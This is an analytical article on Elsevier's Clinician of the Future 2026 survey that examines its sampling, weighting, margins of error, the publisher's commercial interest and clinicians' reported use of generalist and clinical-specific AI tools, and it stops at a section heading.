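# Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2026 survey and the evidence on AI in routine clinical practice

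## The report, its publisher and the kinds of AI it asks about

*Clinician of the Future 2026* is a report by the scientific and medical publisher Elsevier on the working conditions of clinicians, meaning doctors and nurses, and their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its figures come from a survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries. On the report's web page, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), Elsevier says that clinicians face more patients and more complicated cases, while AI "is moving from experimentation into everyday clinical practice". The figure news outlets have repeated most is that 49% of clinicians use AI for work. How much can be concluded from that figure depends on who answered the survey, what they counted as use, and whether records of actual use and trials in clinics are consistent with it.

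Elsevier released the report on 12 May 2026, International Nurses Day, with a first Nurses Edition that presents the nurses' answers separately. The press release was headlined *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026). In July the company presented the findings at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under a Chinese title that translates roughly as "White Paper on the Doctors of the Future". Caixin Global's *Chinese Doctors Outpace Global Peers in AI Adoption Amid Trust Concerns* (2026) led with the figures for China. *专业临床AI工具加速普及，下一道门槛是什么* (金, 2026), a column for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that 435 of the respondents were Chinese.

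On 16 November, six months after the report's release, Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) called it "newly published". All of this coverage draws on the same 2,757 respondents, so the July and November articles add no second measurement. Elsevier ran the survey between the end of 2025 and early 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*, so the earliest answers were about a year old by November, which is a long time for AI tools.

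Elsevier is best known for its journals, among them *The Lancet*, and published more than 795,000 articles in 2025 (RELX, *Corporate Responsibility*). Its parent company, RELX, sells information and analytics to professionals and businesses and had revenues of £9.6 billion in 2025 (RELX, *Fast facts*, 2026). The scientific, technical and medical division, which is essentially Elsevier, brought in £2.7 billion of that (RELX, *Key financial data*). Elsevier sells hospitals and medical schools reference works and software as well as journals, and its press releases now describe it as "a global leader in advanced information and decision support".

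### How the series came to centre on AI

Elsevier produced the first *Clinician of the Future* report with the polling company Ipsos and published it on 15 March 2022, two years into the Covid-19 pandemic. Elsevier's *Doctors and nurses worldwide point to roadmap to future-proof healthcare* (2022) lists the report's subjects as exhaustion, staff shortages, remote consultations and the skills clinicians would need in ten years' time. AI featured in one of many forecasts, with 56% of clinicians predicting that within a decade they would base most of their clinical decisions on tools that use it. Elsevier promised at the time to repeat the survey every year.

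Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, entered the series in 2023. *New report finds doctors and nurses ready to embrace generative AI* (2023) put it in the headline, but the report also covered telehealth, climate sustainability and three other themes. Mulligan (2024), in *Clinician of the future attitudes toward AI*, a set of slides on the programme, describes the 2024 edition as "entirely focused on AI". Elsevier drew that edition from a larger project on attitudes toward AI, which covered researchers as well as clinicians, according to the page for *Clinician of the Future* (2024). When Elsevier now reports that AI use at work has risen 23 percentage points since 2024, it is comparing two surveys that it designed for different purposes.

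The 2025 edition returned to the broader format of workload, staffing and care, but AI led the findings in the press release, *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* (2025), and it has kept that place in 2026. Healthcare in Europe's article describes the earlier editions as concerned with expectations and worries about AI. That fits 2024 and much of 2025. It does not fit 2022, when clinicians had far more to tell Elsevier about burnout. The size of the sample has moved around too:

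| Edition | Released | Clinicians | Countries or markets | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 March 2022 | 2,838 | 111 | One forecast among many |
| 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 2,607 | 116 | Generative AI is one of six themes |
| 2024 | July 2024 | 1,007 | 85 | The only subject |
| 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 2,206 | 109 | Leads the findings |
| 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 2,757 | 118 | A main subject, beside workload |

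### Kinds of tool

Most of the tools the survey asks about run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. The survey groups the tools by their intended users. A generalist AI tool is made for the general public or for any kind of work. Elsevier's usual example is ChatGPT, as in *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows* (Evans, 2025), an article on the previous year's results. A nurse who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a discharge leaflet in plainer words is using a generalist tool.

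A clinical-specific AI tool is one built for clinical work, such as OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI. A hospital doctor might ask one how to adjust a blood thinner dose for a patient with failing kidneys and get a short answer with references.

Elsevier introduced this division after its 2024 survey, which showed clinicians a single list of products. The list included general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as well as medical ones such as OpenEvidence and Google's Med-PaLM. Mulligan reported that about a fifth of clinicians had used ChatGPT for work and about 1% had used OpenEvidence. Elsevier's trend for frequent use of clinical-specific tools therefore covers only 2025 and 2026.

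Two more terms describe software by the job it does, regardless of its intended users. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which is ready for the doctor to correct and sign by the end of the visit. Clinical decision support gives a clinician information or advice on diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient. Its most familiar form, a warning on the prescribing screen that two drugs interact badly, is much older than ChatGPT.

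The terms overlap. ClinicalKey AI is a clinical-specific tool that Elsevier markets as decision support. A doctor who describes a patient to ChatGPT and asks for possible diagnoses is using a generalist tool for the same purpose. An AI scribe is also clinical-specific in the literal sense, but doctors don't ask it medical questions. A percentage for "clinical-specific tools" can therefore cover software with quite different uses and ways of failing.

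Elsevier argues for clinical-specific AI largely on the basis of where its answers come from. A tool that relies only on its training writes a reply from patterns its model learned, with no document to check the reply against. A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first searches a medical library for relevant passages, then passes them to the language model, which writes an answer from them and cites them.

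According to Elsevier's product card, *ClinicalKey AI* (2026), a clinician using the tool types a question in ordinary language. The software interprets and expands the question, searches Elsevier's clinical overviews, drug monographs and journal articles, checks the citations and produces a structured answer. The clinician can then open each citation to see the passage behind it. ClinicalKey AI has no access to patient records, so any details about the patient must come from the clinician's question. Elsevier also rules out using it for emergency triage or as a standalone tool for diagnosis or treatment.

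Rhett Alden, the chief technology officer of Elsevier's health business, told TechTarget that clinicians often wrongly assume Elsevier trained a language model on its own data. A support page, *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?* (2026), describes several language models paired with search engines. In ClinicalKey AI, as in ChatGPT, an LLM still writes the answer, and it can misread a good source. Retrieval makes such a mistake easier to catch because the reader can compare the answer with the source passage. It also makes the answer depend on what the library holds, and Elsevier acknowledges on the product card that recent literature may be missing.

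Generalist tools differ less from specialist ones than Elsevier's marketing suggests, since ChatGPT and its rivals can search the web before they answer. The difference is mostly in the quality of the sources they draw on. Researchers have had to test whether better sources produce better answers, using graders who did not know which tool had written each answer.

### Elsevier's commercial interest

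Elsevier makes money when hospitals and clinicians choose clinical-specific tools over generalist ones. It announced one such tool, ClinicalKey AI, on 29 February 2024 in *Elsevier Health launches ClinicalKey AI* (2024). Elsevier developed it with OpenEvidence, whose own product clinicians now also use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Elsevier Health, partners unveil conversational AI decision support tool*, Elsevier sold ClinicalKey AI as a paid addition to ClinicalKey, a reference service used by thousands of health systems and medical schools.

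The edition of the survey devoted entirely to AI followed five months after that launch. The timing proves little by itself, because by 2024 almost every survey of professionals was asking about AI. But Elsevier does interpret the results with its customers in mind. In the 2024 survey, 58% of clinicians said that their institution was making no preparations for AI or that they knew of none. Mulligan offered two interpretations, that the tools were still young and that AI readiness is "an opportunity area where the institutions we serve need support".

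Elsevier has the same interest in the survey's findings on nurses, because it has an AI tool to sell them. By April 2026 it had a product called ClinicalKey for Nursing AI, which it describes on a support page also titled *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?* (2026). The Nurses Edition appeared the following month, with the message that nurses lack AI tools of their own. They may well lack good ones. The edition's web page, *Clinician of the Future 2026: Nurses edition* (2026), closes by recommending "AI-enabled clinical decision support embedded into care workflows".

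Elsevier's interest shows most clearly in how it describes the numbers. Among clinicians who use AI for work, 34% use clinical-specific tools frequently or always. Elsevier's web page for the report presents this as growth, up from 22% a year earlier. Its press release presents the same figure as a shortfall, "only a third of that group", under a heading that AI use is often not fit for purpose. The press release's introduction to the findings also refers to an "over-reliance" on non-clinical tools. This is Elsevier's own judgement, as respondents reported how often they use each kind of tool and how they rate it, not whether they rely on it too much.

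By early August 2026 the survey had turned up in outright marketing. Goyal, in *Free, open and unaccountable?*, an Elsevier white paper on generalist AI in European healthcare, cites the finding that nearly half of clinicians use AI for work and that more than half of those users often turn to generalist tools. He then argues that such tools are unsafe for clinical work, and presents ClinicalKey AI as "one example of a system built specifically for healthcare". The last page offers a free 90-day trial of it. Goyal, who signs as a "clinical executive and practising clinician", lists several failures of other products, including a test in which a generalist tool underrated the urgency of about half the emergency cases. He gives no test result for ClinicalKey AI. (The link to that study carries the tag that ChatGPT adds to links in its answers, so somebody preparing the paper seems to have found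 it with the kind of tool the paper warns against.)

This material also overstates some of the survey's findings. Elsevier's download page for the white paper, *Free, open and unaccountable?* (2026), describes AI as reshaping practice across Europe, "with nearly half of clinicians now reporting regular use". That figure, 49%, is worldwide and includes clinicians who use AI for work only occasionally. Goyal writes that fewer than half of healthcare organisations report having effective AI governance, but the ratings came from individual doctors and nurses judging the places where they work. He also cites the European Union's AI Act as a reason to prefer governed tools. RELX is one of 32 companies on the official forum that advises the European Commission on implementing that law.

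None of this makes the survey's numbers wrong, and there are some reasons to trust them. Elsevier has run the series for five years, so later answers can be compared with earlier ones, although the 2024 edition fits poorly with the others. It has also published results that don't help its sales, such as the fall since 2025 in clinicians' hopes that AI will save time and speed up diagnosis, which 金 reported from the July launch. The finding that only 37% of clinicians consider today's AI tools trustworthy is a weaker sign of candour, since a company that advertises trustworthy AI can use it in its marketing. Most usefully, Elsevier has put the survey questions and data tables for both the main report and the Nurses Edition on its website as a "databook", so anyone who doubts the press release can check what Elsevier asked and whom it asked.

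## How the survey was done and what its percentages can bear

When Elsevier announced the 2026 survey, it did not say how many of the 2,757 respondents were doctors and how many were nurses, or how it had recruited them and weighted their answers. It did explain all this for the 2022 and 2025 surveys, which shared the same basic design. The 2026 results are consistent with that design where they can be checked arithmetically, so the earlier reports are a reasonable guide to the latest survey.

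### Who got an invitation and who answered

For the 2022 report, *Clinician of the Future*, Elsevier and Ipsos emailed invitations to 415,160 people. They took the names from a database of authors in 9,000 health journals and books, from a commercial survey panel, and from the users of Elsevier products such as ClinicalKey. To qualify, a person had to be practising as a doctor, nurse, midwife or physician assistant. (Elsevier counts physician assistants, who examine and treat patients alongside doctors, with the doctors.)

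Of the people invited, only 8,935 clicked the link. Of those, 1,588 were screened out and 4,509 gave up partway through. That left 2,838 respondents, or about seven in every thousand people invited. Elsevier acknowledged that this was a low response rate even for an online survey of this kind.

*Clinician of the Future 2025* (Mulligan, West, Goodchild and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sources, but with a different panel company and the addition of Elsevier's marketing databases. The questionnaire took 10 to 15 minutes.

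Each source probably shifts the figure for AI use. Clinicians who publish are more likely to work in teaching hospitals and to spend part of the week reading and writing papers, which a language model can speed up. A cardiologist who uses ChatGPT only to polish a manuscript is using AI for work, but may never have used it for a patient. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors in the 2026 survey tended to use generalist tools for medical research and professional education.

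ClinicalKey users already look up clinical questions on a screen, and many have employers that pay for the service. Including them should raise the figure for clinical-specific AI in particular, since Elsevier sells ClinicalKey AI as an add-on to ClinicalKey. It might slightly lower the figure for generalist tools, because these clinicians have an alternative. Elsevier's marketing databases probably have a similar effect.

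The effect of the commercial panel is harder to predict. Its members signed up to answer surveys online, which suggests that they are comfortable with computers. But a panel also reaches clinicians who have never published a paper or had an Elsevier login, so it may bring the total closer to ordinary practice. Elsevier's account of the method does not give the number of respondents from each source for either year, so nobody outside the company can work out the net effect. The figures for AI use seem more likely to be too high than too low.

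The survey's findings on workload have a similar problem, but the direction of the bias is less clear. Exhausted clinicians may have no time for a 15-minute questionnaire, or may welcome the chance to complain. In 2022, about six in ten of the eligible people who started the survey did not finish it.

### Weighting by profession and region

The 2025 sample had 1,781 doctors and 425 nurses. To correct for this imbalance, Elsevier weighted the answers so that each group contributed half of the total, which made each nurse's answer count about 4.2 times as much as each doctor's.

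The 2026 totals are also consistent with counting doctors and nurses equally. Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future* page reports that 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses use AI for work. These average 49%, the published total. AI training is a better test because the professions differ more on it. According to Fierce Healthcare, 18% of doctors and 46% of nurses gave their institution a good rating for AI training. These average 32%, also the published total. With four doctors to every nurse and no weighting, the total would have been about 23%.

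Equal halves give doctors more influence than their numbers would. The World Health Organization's estimates for 2020 put the world's workforce at about 12.7 million doctors and 29.1 million nurses. With those counts as weights, the share of clinicians who use AI for work becomes:

(12.7 × 57% + 29.1 × 41%) ÷ 41.8 ≈ 46%

Any ratio between two and three nurses per doctor gives 45% or 46%, so the exact headcounts hardly matter. The rating for AI training changes more, from 32% to about 37%, because nurses rate it much higher than doctors do. Elsevier's decision to weight the professions equally is defensible, and it said in 2022 that it wanted each to have the same influence on the result. But this makes the 49% a midpoint between doctors and nurses. The share of the world's doctors and nurses who use AI for work would be a few points lower, even if every respondent were typical of their profession.

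An average of two halves, here doctors and nurses, can also stay the same when one rises and the other falls. In 2025 the figure was 48% for doctors and 48% overall, so it was about 48% for nurses too. In the next survey the figure was 57% for doctors and 41% for nurses, but the total had risen by only one point.

Elsevier weights by region too. In 2022 Asia-Pacific made up 30% of respondents but 48% of the weighted total, while Europe, the Middle East and Africa together made up 49% of respondents but 32% of the weighted total. One answer from Asia-Pacific carried about as much weight as two and a half from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The raw sample was lopsided, with 604 people from the UK and 499 from China.

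The regional mix affects the global results because clinicians' answers differ widely by region. In 2026 about half of clinicians in Europe and North America thought they had enough time to provide good care, compared with 65% to 75% in the other regions, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026*. The global figure of 65% depends heavily on the weight given to Asia. Elsevier took its population figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022 and from the Pharma Factbook in 2025, so the regional weights may have changed between those years.

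### Sampling error, and the larger doubt about volunteers

Weighting corrects the mix at some cost in precision, because a small number of heavily weighted answers carry much of the total. In 2025, half of the result came from 425 nurses. The cost can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. For two groups that count for half each, it is:

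4 ÷ (1/1,781 + 1/425) ≈ 1,370

For a percentage near 50, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,370), or about 2.6 points either way. If all 2,206 people had counted equally, the margin would have been 2.1 points.

Regional weighting widens the margin of error further. Elsevier put the efficiency of this weighting at 77.7% in its 2022 press release, available on the website of the Primary Care Collaborative, an American non-profit. This means the weighted sample was as precise as an unweighted one about 22% smaller. A similar loss in 2025 would have widened the margin to 3 percentage points.

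The rise in AI use from 48% to 49% could easily be due to chance. If the 2026 survey was about as precise as the one before, the two totals would need to differ by around 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The apparent fall among nurses, from 48% to 41%, is less clear. A sample of 425 nurses has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so unless Elsevier surveyed many more nurses in 2026, a 7-point drop is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

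Figures for single countries are much less reliable. The 2025 report put AI use at work in the UK at 34%, based on 78 doctors and 31 nurses, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. 金 reported that the figure for China was 71% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Much of that fall seems more likely to come from a change in who answered than from clinicians using AI less, since the 2025 sample included only 60 Chinese nurses.

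Elsevier did not draw its respondents at random from the world's clinicians, but all of these margins of error are calculated as if it had. They cover only the chance variation in random sampling, and clinicians who like AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about the future of their profession.

A made-up example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that 39% of the clinicians invited use AI for work, and that nine in every thousand users complete the survey, compared with six in every thousand non-users. The overall response rate is then about seven in a thousand, as it was in 2022, but AI users make up 49% of respondents. That is an error of 10 points, almost four times the calculated margin, from a difference of three responses per thousand. Inviting another million people with the same response rates would make the margin smaller but leave the error unchanged, so the margin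 would be more misleading.

Nobody knows whether response rates differed in this way, but Elsevier warned in both reports that volunteers may not represent a country's clinicians and that its tests of statistical significance are only "indicative". News coverage of the survey rarely includes this warning.

### What the waves have in common

Each year's round of a repeated survey is called a wave. Elsevier has run five, with samples and questions that match only in part:

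| Edition | When clinicians answered | Respondents | Main questions that match other waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October to December 2021 | 2,838 (1,691 doctors, 39 physician assistants, 1,108 nurses and midwives) | Time for good care; plans to leave |
| 2023 | Before September 2023 | 2,607 | Time for good care; plans to leave |
| 2024 | Before July 2024 | 1,007 | AI use at work, loosely |
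| 2025 | March to April 2025 | 2,206 (1,781 doctors and physician assistants, 425 nurses) | Time for good care; plans to leave; AI use at work; frequent use of each kind of tool |
| 2026 | End of 2025 to early 2026 | 2,757 | As in 2025 |

The 2025 and 2026 waves are the easiest to compare, although they are less than a year apart. The clearest change is a 12-point rise in frequent use of clinical-specific tools. Elsevier calculated both percentages among clinicians who use AI for work, and the rise is too large for sampling error to explain, even in this smaller group. A change in the mix of panel members and ClinicalKey users could still account for some of it.

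Even between these two waves, some questions changed, including the period over which clinicians compared patient numbers. In 2025, 69% were seeing more patients than two years earlier. In 2026, 61% were seeing more than one year earlier, according to Elsevier's web page, *Clinician of the Future 2026*. The lower figure doesn't show that the pressure has eased, because patient numbers have less time to grow in one year than in two.

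Comparisons with 2024 need more care. *Clinician of the Future 2025* puts the 8% of clinicians who said in 2024 that they used AI "a lot" next to the 50% who used generalist tools frequently or always in 2025. The answer options had changed between the surveys, and the 50% covers only clinicians who use AI for work. They were 48% of the sample, so the 50% comes to 24% of all clinicians. Use may well have tripled in a year, but comparing the printed figures gives a sixfold increase.

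Changes in the sample also affect the longer trends on workload. Nurses and midwives fell from 39% of respondents in 2022 to 19% in 2025, and the number of UK respondents fell from 604 to 109. Weighting can restore the balance between professions and regions, but the nurses who answered in 2025 may still differ from those who answered in 2022, for instance in age or in the kind of ward they work on.

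### How a press release can change a finding

In its 2026 press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out*, Elsevier states that 68% of clinicians "report insufficient AI training" and that 60% "lack confidence in AI governance and oversight". Elsevier seems to have calculated both figures by subtracting approval rates from 100%, since 金 reported that 32% of clinicians approved of their institution's AI training and 40% approved of its AI governance.

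In 2025 Elsevier counted a rating of "good or very good" as approval. If it did so again in 2026, the 68% includes everyone who rated their institution's training as middling or poor, and perhaps those who didn't know.

Neutral answers are common in this survey series. On four questions about AI in the 2025 survey, 23% to 36% of clinicians neither agreed nor disagreed. One question asked whether clinicians who use AI will provide better care within two to three years than those who don't, and 41% agreed while 27% disagreed. If Elsevier reported this result the way it seems to have reported the one on training, it would become "59% doubt that AI will improve care", more than double the share who disagreed.

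If a similar proportion gave a middling answer about training in 2026, between 32% and 45% of clinicians rated it badly. For governance, the range would be 24% to 37%. These estimates are rough because clinicians may be more decided about their own workplace than about the future. Elsevier's databook has the answer tables needed to check them. Until someone does, it is safer to say that 32% of clinicians rate their institution's AI training well.

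The press release also changes what counts as using AI. In the 2025 report, the 48% are clinicians who "have used an AI tool for work purposes", which would include a nurse who tried ChatGPT once. On the 2026 web page, 49% "use it for work". In the press release, the 41% of nurses and 57% of doctors included in that total "use AI regularly".

Elsevier's other results rule out the strongest of these descriptions. Among clinicians who use AI for work, 56% use generalist tools frequently or always, and 34% use clinical-specific tools that often. Even if these groups did not overlap, 10% of users would use neither kind frequently. Many clinicians must belong to both groups, so the actual share must be higher. The next line of the press release adds to the confusion by using "regularly" for this stricter measure.

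A smaller change in wording affects the finding in the headline. On its web page, Elsevier reports that 41% of nurses feel their views are rarely or never adequately represented in "organizational decision-making", but in its press release the same 41% feel left out of "AI decision-making". A nurse who feels ignored about staffing levels and has no opinion on how the hospital chooses its software fits only the first description.

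## How many clinicians use AI, which tools and for what

Elsevier's headline figure of 49% for AI use is an average of rates that now differ between doctors (57%) and nurses (41%). According to Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (2026), 2,065 doctors and 692 nurses answered the survey. The margins of error are therefore about 2 points for doctors and 4 for nurses, before adjusting for regional weighting, so chance can't explain the 16-point gap.

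### Current use or any use ever

The 48% in the 2025 survey includes anyone who had used AI for work at least once. Evans compared it with the 76% of clinicians who had ever used an AI tool for any reason. More than a quarter of clinicians had therefore used AI, but never for work.

Elsevier describes the 2026 figure in the present tense, and the results offer a clue to whether the question also changed. Anyone who had used AI for work by April 2025 could still truthfully say so in January 2026. If Elsevier asked about any past use both times, the share of clinicians reporting it should have risen or stayed level, apart from the small effect of retirements and new recruits.

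Reported AI use among nurses fell from about 48% to 41%, close to the largest drop that chance alone could plausibly explain. Elsevier may have begun asking about current use, which would exclude nurses who had tried AI and stopped. Or the mix of nurses who responded may have been different in 2026.

Some news coverage implied more frequent use than the survey question supports. Axios reported that 41% of nurses used AI tools "frequently", a stronger word than the "regularly" in Elsevier's press release. Caixin Global wrote that more than half of China's clinical professionals use AI "in their daily work", though it may have meant only "at work". Elsevier asked about frequency in a separate question, and those figures were much lower.

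### China and other countries

In the 2026 survey, 56% of clinicians and 72% of doctors in China used AI at work, as 金 reported. If Elsevier gives doctors and nurses equal weight within each country, as it does worldwide, the figure for nurses in China must be about 40%, close to the 41% for nurses globally. China's lead over the rest of the world would then come entirely from its doctors.

Xiang Peng, who heads the AI and information department at a large university hospital in Hangzhou, told 金 that China does not yet have any new-generation AI in service that directly assists diagnosis and treatment, and that all such systems are still in clinical validation or testing. If that is right, most of the 72% of doctors who use AI must be using it for other purposes, or consulting tools that their hospitals have not formally adopted.

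Xiang's hospital runs a system that matches patients with the right specialist, and more than 10,000 patients a year benefit from it. A doctor there could see better-matched patients without opening an AI tool, and would then answer "no" to Elsevier's question.

For other countries the fullest figures are those of *Clinician of the Future 2025*:

| Place | Clinicians who had used AI for work, 2025 | Doctors surveyed | Nurses surveyed |
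|---|---|---|---|
| World | 48% | 1,781 | 425 |
| Asia-Pacific | 56% | 990 | 180 |
| China | 71% | 421 | 60 |
| Japan | 47% | 137 | 33 |
| India | 41% | 257 | 35 |
| United States | 36% | 160 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 78 | 31 |

China's figure was twice that of the US or the UK, too large a difference for small samples to explain. India's had more than tripled from 12% in 2024. Japan's overall figure looks average, but 60% of its doctors used AI for work, compared with 48% of doctors worldwide. The same calculation as for China gives about 34% for Japanese nurses, although only 33 of them took part.

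The American figure was low partly because of clinicians' attitudes. Among clinicians in the 2024 survey who did not yet use AI, those in North America were the least likely to expect to use it.

### Why the total stopped rising

The share of clinicians who use AI for work rose from 26% in 2024 to 48% in 2025 and 49% in 2026. Elsevier's press release correctly describes the 2026 figure as "up 23 percentage points on 2024", but 22 of those points came by spring 2025. Elsevier's series page, *Clinician of the Future*, says that "adoption is rising". 金 did report the small change since 2025 and interpreted it as a sign that AI is entering a mature, stable phase in which clinicians care less about whether to use it than about how to use it well.

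The latest survey ran from December 2025 to February 2026, according to TechTarget, only about nine months after the previous one. If the earlier rise from 26% to 48% took a full year, the same pace would have brought the share to about 65% in nine months, and half that pace would have brought it to about 57%. The short gap can explain a smaller rise, but hardly a rise of only one point.

The figures for doctors are also hard to reconcile with a real plateau. Their use rose from 48% to 57%, and with so many doctors in both samples, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 4 points. In 2024, 66% of the clinicians who were not using AI expected to start within two to five years. If they all did, the share of clinicians using AI would reach about 75% at some point between 2026 and 2029.

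A change in the sample is a better candidate, because the falls are concentrated in groups where Elsevier's numbers were weakest. The figure for China dropped by 15 points, and China is big enough to matter to the total. Chinese clinicians made up 22% of respondents in 2025 and 16% in 2026. The published method notes don't give the weight that Elsevier assigned to them, but suppose it was a fifth of the total in both years. The share using AI in the rest of the world would then be:

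2025: (48% − 0.2 × 71%) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 42%

2026: (49% − 0.2 × 56%) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 47%

On that assumption, use outside China rose by 5 points. If China's weight was only a tenth, the rise was about 3 points. The drop in China seems to reflect who answered the survey more than clinicians giving up AI. China's 2025 figure was therefore probably too high, as was the worldwide figure of 48%. Worldwide use in 2025 may have been a few points lower than reported, and growth since then a few points greater.

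A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how heavily clinicians use AI. A doctor who tried ChatGPT once in 2025 and consulted it ten times a day in 2026 counts as one user in both years. Among clinicians who use AI for work, frequent use of both generalist and clinical-specific tools did increase. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that US doctors reported using AI for an average of 2.3 tasks, up from 1.1 in 2023.

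The evidence that AI use has plateaued is weak. More doctors started using AI and existing users used it more often, but a change in who answered the survey, probably mainly among Chinese nurses, offset most of the growth in the overall figure. The next survey should help show whether use has plateaued, if Elsevier keeps the question and sample consistent.

### Generalist and clinical-specific tools

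Most clinicians who use AI for work have used both generalist and clinical-specific tools. In 2025, 97% of them had used a generalist tool for work and 76% had used a clinical-specific one, so at least 73% had used both and at most 3% had used only clinical-specific tools. In its press release, Elsevier presents the two kinds of tool as alternatives, writing that clinicians "rely instead" on general tools when they are not using clinical-specific ones.

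In Elsevier's 2026 survey, 49% of clinicians use AI for work. Of those, 56% frequently use generalist tools and 34% frequently use clinical-specific tools. That works out to about 27% and 17% of all clinicians, respectively.

| Uses the tool frequently or always | AI users, 2025 | All clinicians, 2025 | AI users, 2026 | All clinicians, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 50% | 24% | 56% | 27% |
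| Clinical-specific | 22% | 11% | 34% | 17% |
| Either kind | 50% to 72% | 24% to 35% | 56% to 90% | 27% to 44% |

The last row is a range because the published percentages don't show how many clinicians frequently use both types of tool. The combined share in 2026 is 27% if everyone who frequently uses a clinical-specific tool also frequently uses a generalist one, and 44% if nobody frequently uses both.

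The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, and a reasonable guess is about a third of all clinicians. If frequent use of one kind of tool were unrelated to frequent use of the other, 71% of AI users would use at least one kind frequently, which is 35% of all clinicians. Enthusiasts probably use both, which would lower that figure. Some hospitals may provide a clinical tool and discourage ChatGPT, which would raise it.

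The 12-point rise in the use of clinical-specific tools among AI users works out at only about six more in every hundred clinicians overall. Frequent use of generalist tools also rose over the same period, so clinicians seem to have added specialist tools to the general ones. Elsevier asked individuals about their own habits, and a doctor can sign up for a clinical tool without the hospital's involvement. The figures therefore don't show that healthcare organisations are starting to "move beyond experimentation with consumer-grade AI systems", which is how Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026* interprets the rise.

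Doctors and nurses differ more in their use of clinical-specific AI tools than Elsevier's comparison suggests. The web page for the Nurses Edition of *Clinician of the Future 2026* reports that 30% of nurses and 37% of doctors use these tools frequently, but it counts only those who use AI. A smaller share of nurses than doctors use AI at all. When non-users are included, about 12% of nurses and 21% of doctors use the tools frequently.

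Fierce Healthcare reported that North America had the highest use of clinical-specific tools of any region in 2026, although the American figure for AI use had been low the year before. Both can be true if Elsevier again calculated the percentage among AI users. In that case, North America may have the highest share among AI users but not among all clinicians. If 36% of American clinicians still used AI for work, nearly half of those users would have to use clinical-specific tools frequently to match the worldwide figure of 17% of all clinicians.

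### Tasks

In 2026 doctors and nurses reported different uses for each kind of tool. Doctors use generalist tools mainly for medical research and professional education, and are less likely to use them to communicate with patients or analyse medical images, according to Fierce Healthcare. Nurses use them most for professional education and upskilling, followed by patient education and then medical research. Doctors mostly use clinical-specific tools for clinical decisions and second opinions in complex cases, while nurses use them to monitor patients or support decisions about their care.

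So doctors seem to use generalist tools mainly for work that doesn't directly involve patients. They might ask ChatGPT to explain a new class of drug, but ask a clinical tool about a particular patient. The division is less clear for nurses, who use generalist tools for patient education. If a nurse uses ChatGPT to explain wound care in simple language, a patient will act on that explanation at home.

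These are rankings without percentages. For the proportion of clinicians who use AI for each task, *Clinician of the Future 2025* has the most detail:

| Task | Already used AI for it, 2025 | Would like to |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying drug interactions | 30% | 59% |
| Writing patient letters | 23% | 55% |
| Writing clinical notes | 22% | 55% |
| Getting a second opinion on a complex case | 22% | about 51% |
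| Analysing medical images | 21% | 60% |
| Getting a multidisciplinary overview of a complex case | 21% | 57% |
| Summarising a patient's medication | 20% | 62% |
| Making clinical decisions | 16% | 48% |

Another 17% used AI to write pre-authorisations, which are requests for an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. For each task, fewer than a third of clinicians used AI. Elsevier wrote in its 2025 report that AI use for any specific clinical activity "remains relatively low".

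Clinicians who used AI for medical images were more likely to use a clinical-specific tool than those who used it for clinical notes or patient letters. That makes sense, as hospitals have specialist software for reading scans. For images, 21% of clinicians used AI, including 16% who used a clinical-specific tool. The figures were 22% and 11% for clinical notes, and 23% and about 10% for patient letters.

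The figure for drug interactions is less clear. Elsevier writes that 15% "of those already using AI in this way" use a clinical-specific tool, which would mean that the great majority check interactions with a generalist tool such as ChatGPT. It may have meant 15% of all clinicians, in line with its other figures, in which case about half of those who use AI for this check use a specialist tool. Either reading implies that many clinicians use a generalist tool for a check where a wrong answer could harm a patient. Some of the 30% who reported using AI for this check may have been thinking of the automatic warnings on their prescribing screens.

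Making clinical decisions was the least common use of AI. Elsevier's press release, *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey*, says that "only 16%" of clinicians were using AI for this purpose. That figure appears to be a share of all clinicians surveyed, because the same passage describes the 48% who would like to use AI this way as a share of the survey's participants. On that basis, one in three of those who had used AI for work had used it for a clinical decision. In Europe, 11% of all clinicians had done so.

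A further 37% worldwide did not want to use AI for this purpose, and the proportion was higher in Europe (46%), North America (49%) and the UK (53%). A smaller share of clinicians, 27%, did not want second opinions from AI.

The wording of the question may have lowered the 16% figure. Using AI to "make clinical decisions" can sound like handing over the decision, which the clinicians who wrote comments firmly opposed. One doctor in Asia-Pacific wanted information from AI but added, "I need to keep authority over the final outcomes". That doctor might have said "no" to clinical decisions and "yes" to drug interactions, even though finding an interaction often changes the prescription. AI had a part in the decisions of more than 16% of clinicians in 2025, and the 30% who used it to look for drug interactions is a better indication of the true share.

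Elsevier's 2026 press release has no percentage to compare with the 16%. The share has probably risen, because clinical decisions are now doctors' top use for clinical-specific tools and frequent use of those tools has increased. The change in ranking is limited evidence, though, because the 2025 table covers all clinicians and both kinds of tool, while the 2026 list covers only doctors' uses of clinical-specific tools, so image analysis could still be more common overall.

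### "Mainstream" and "routine"

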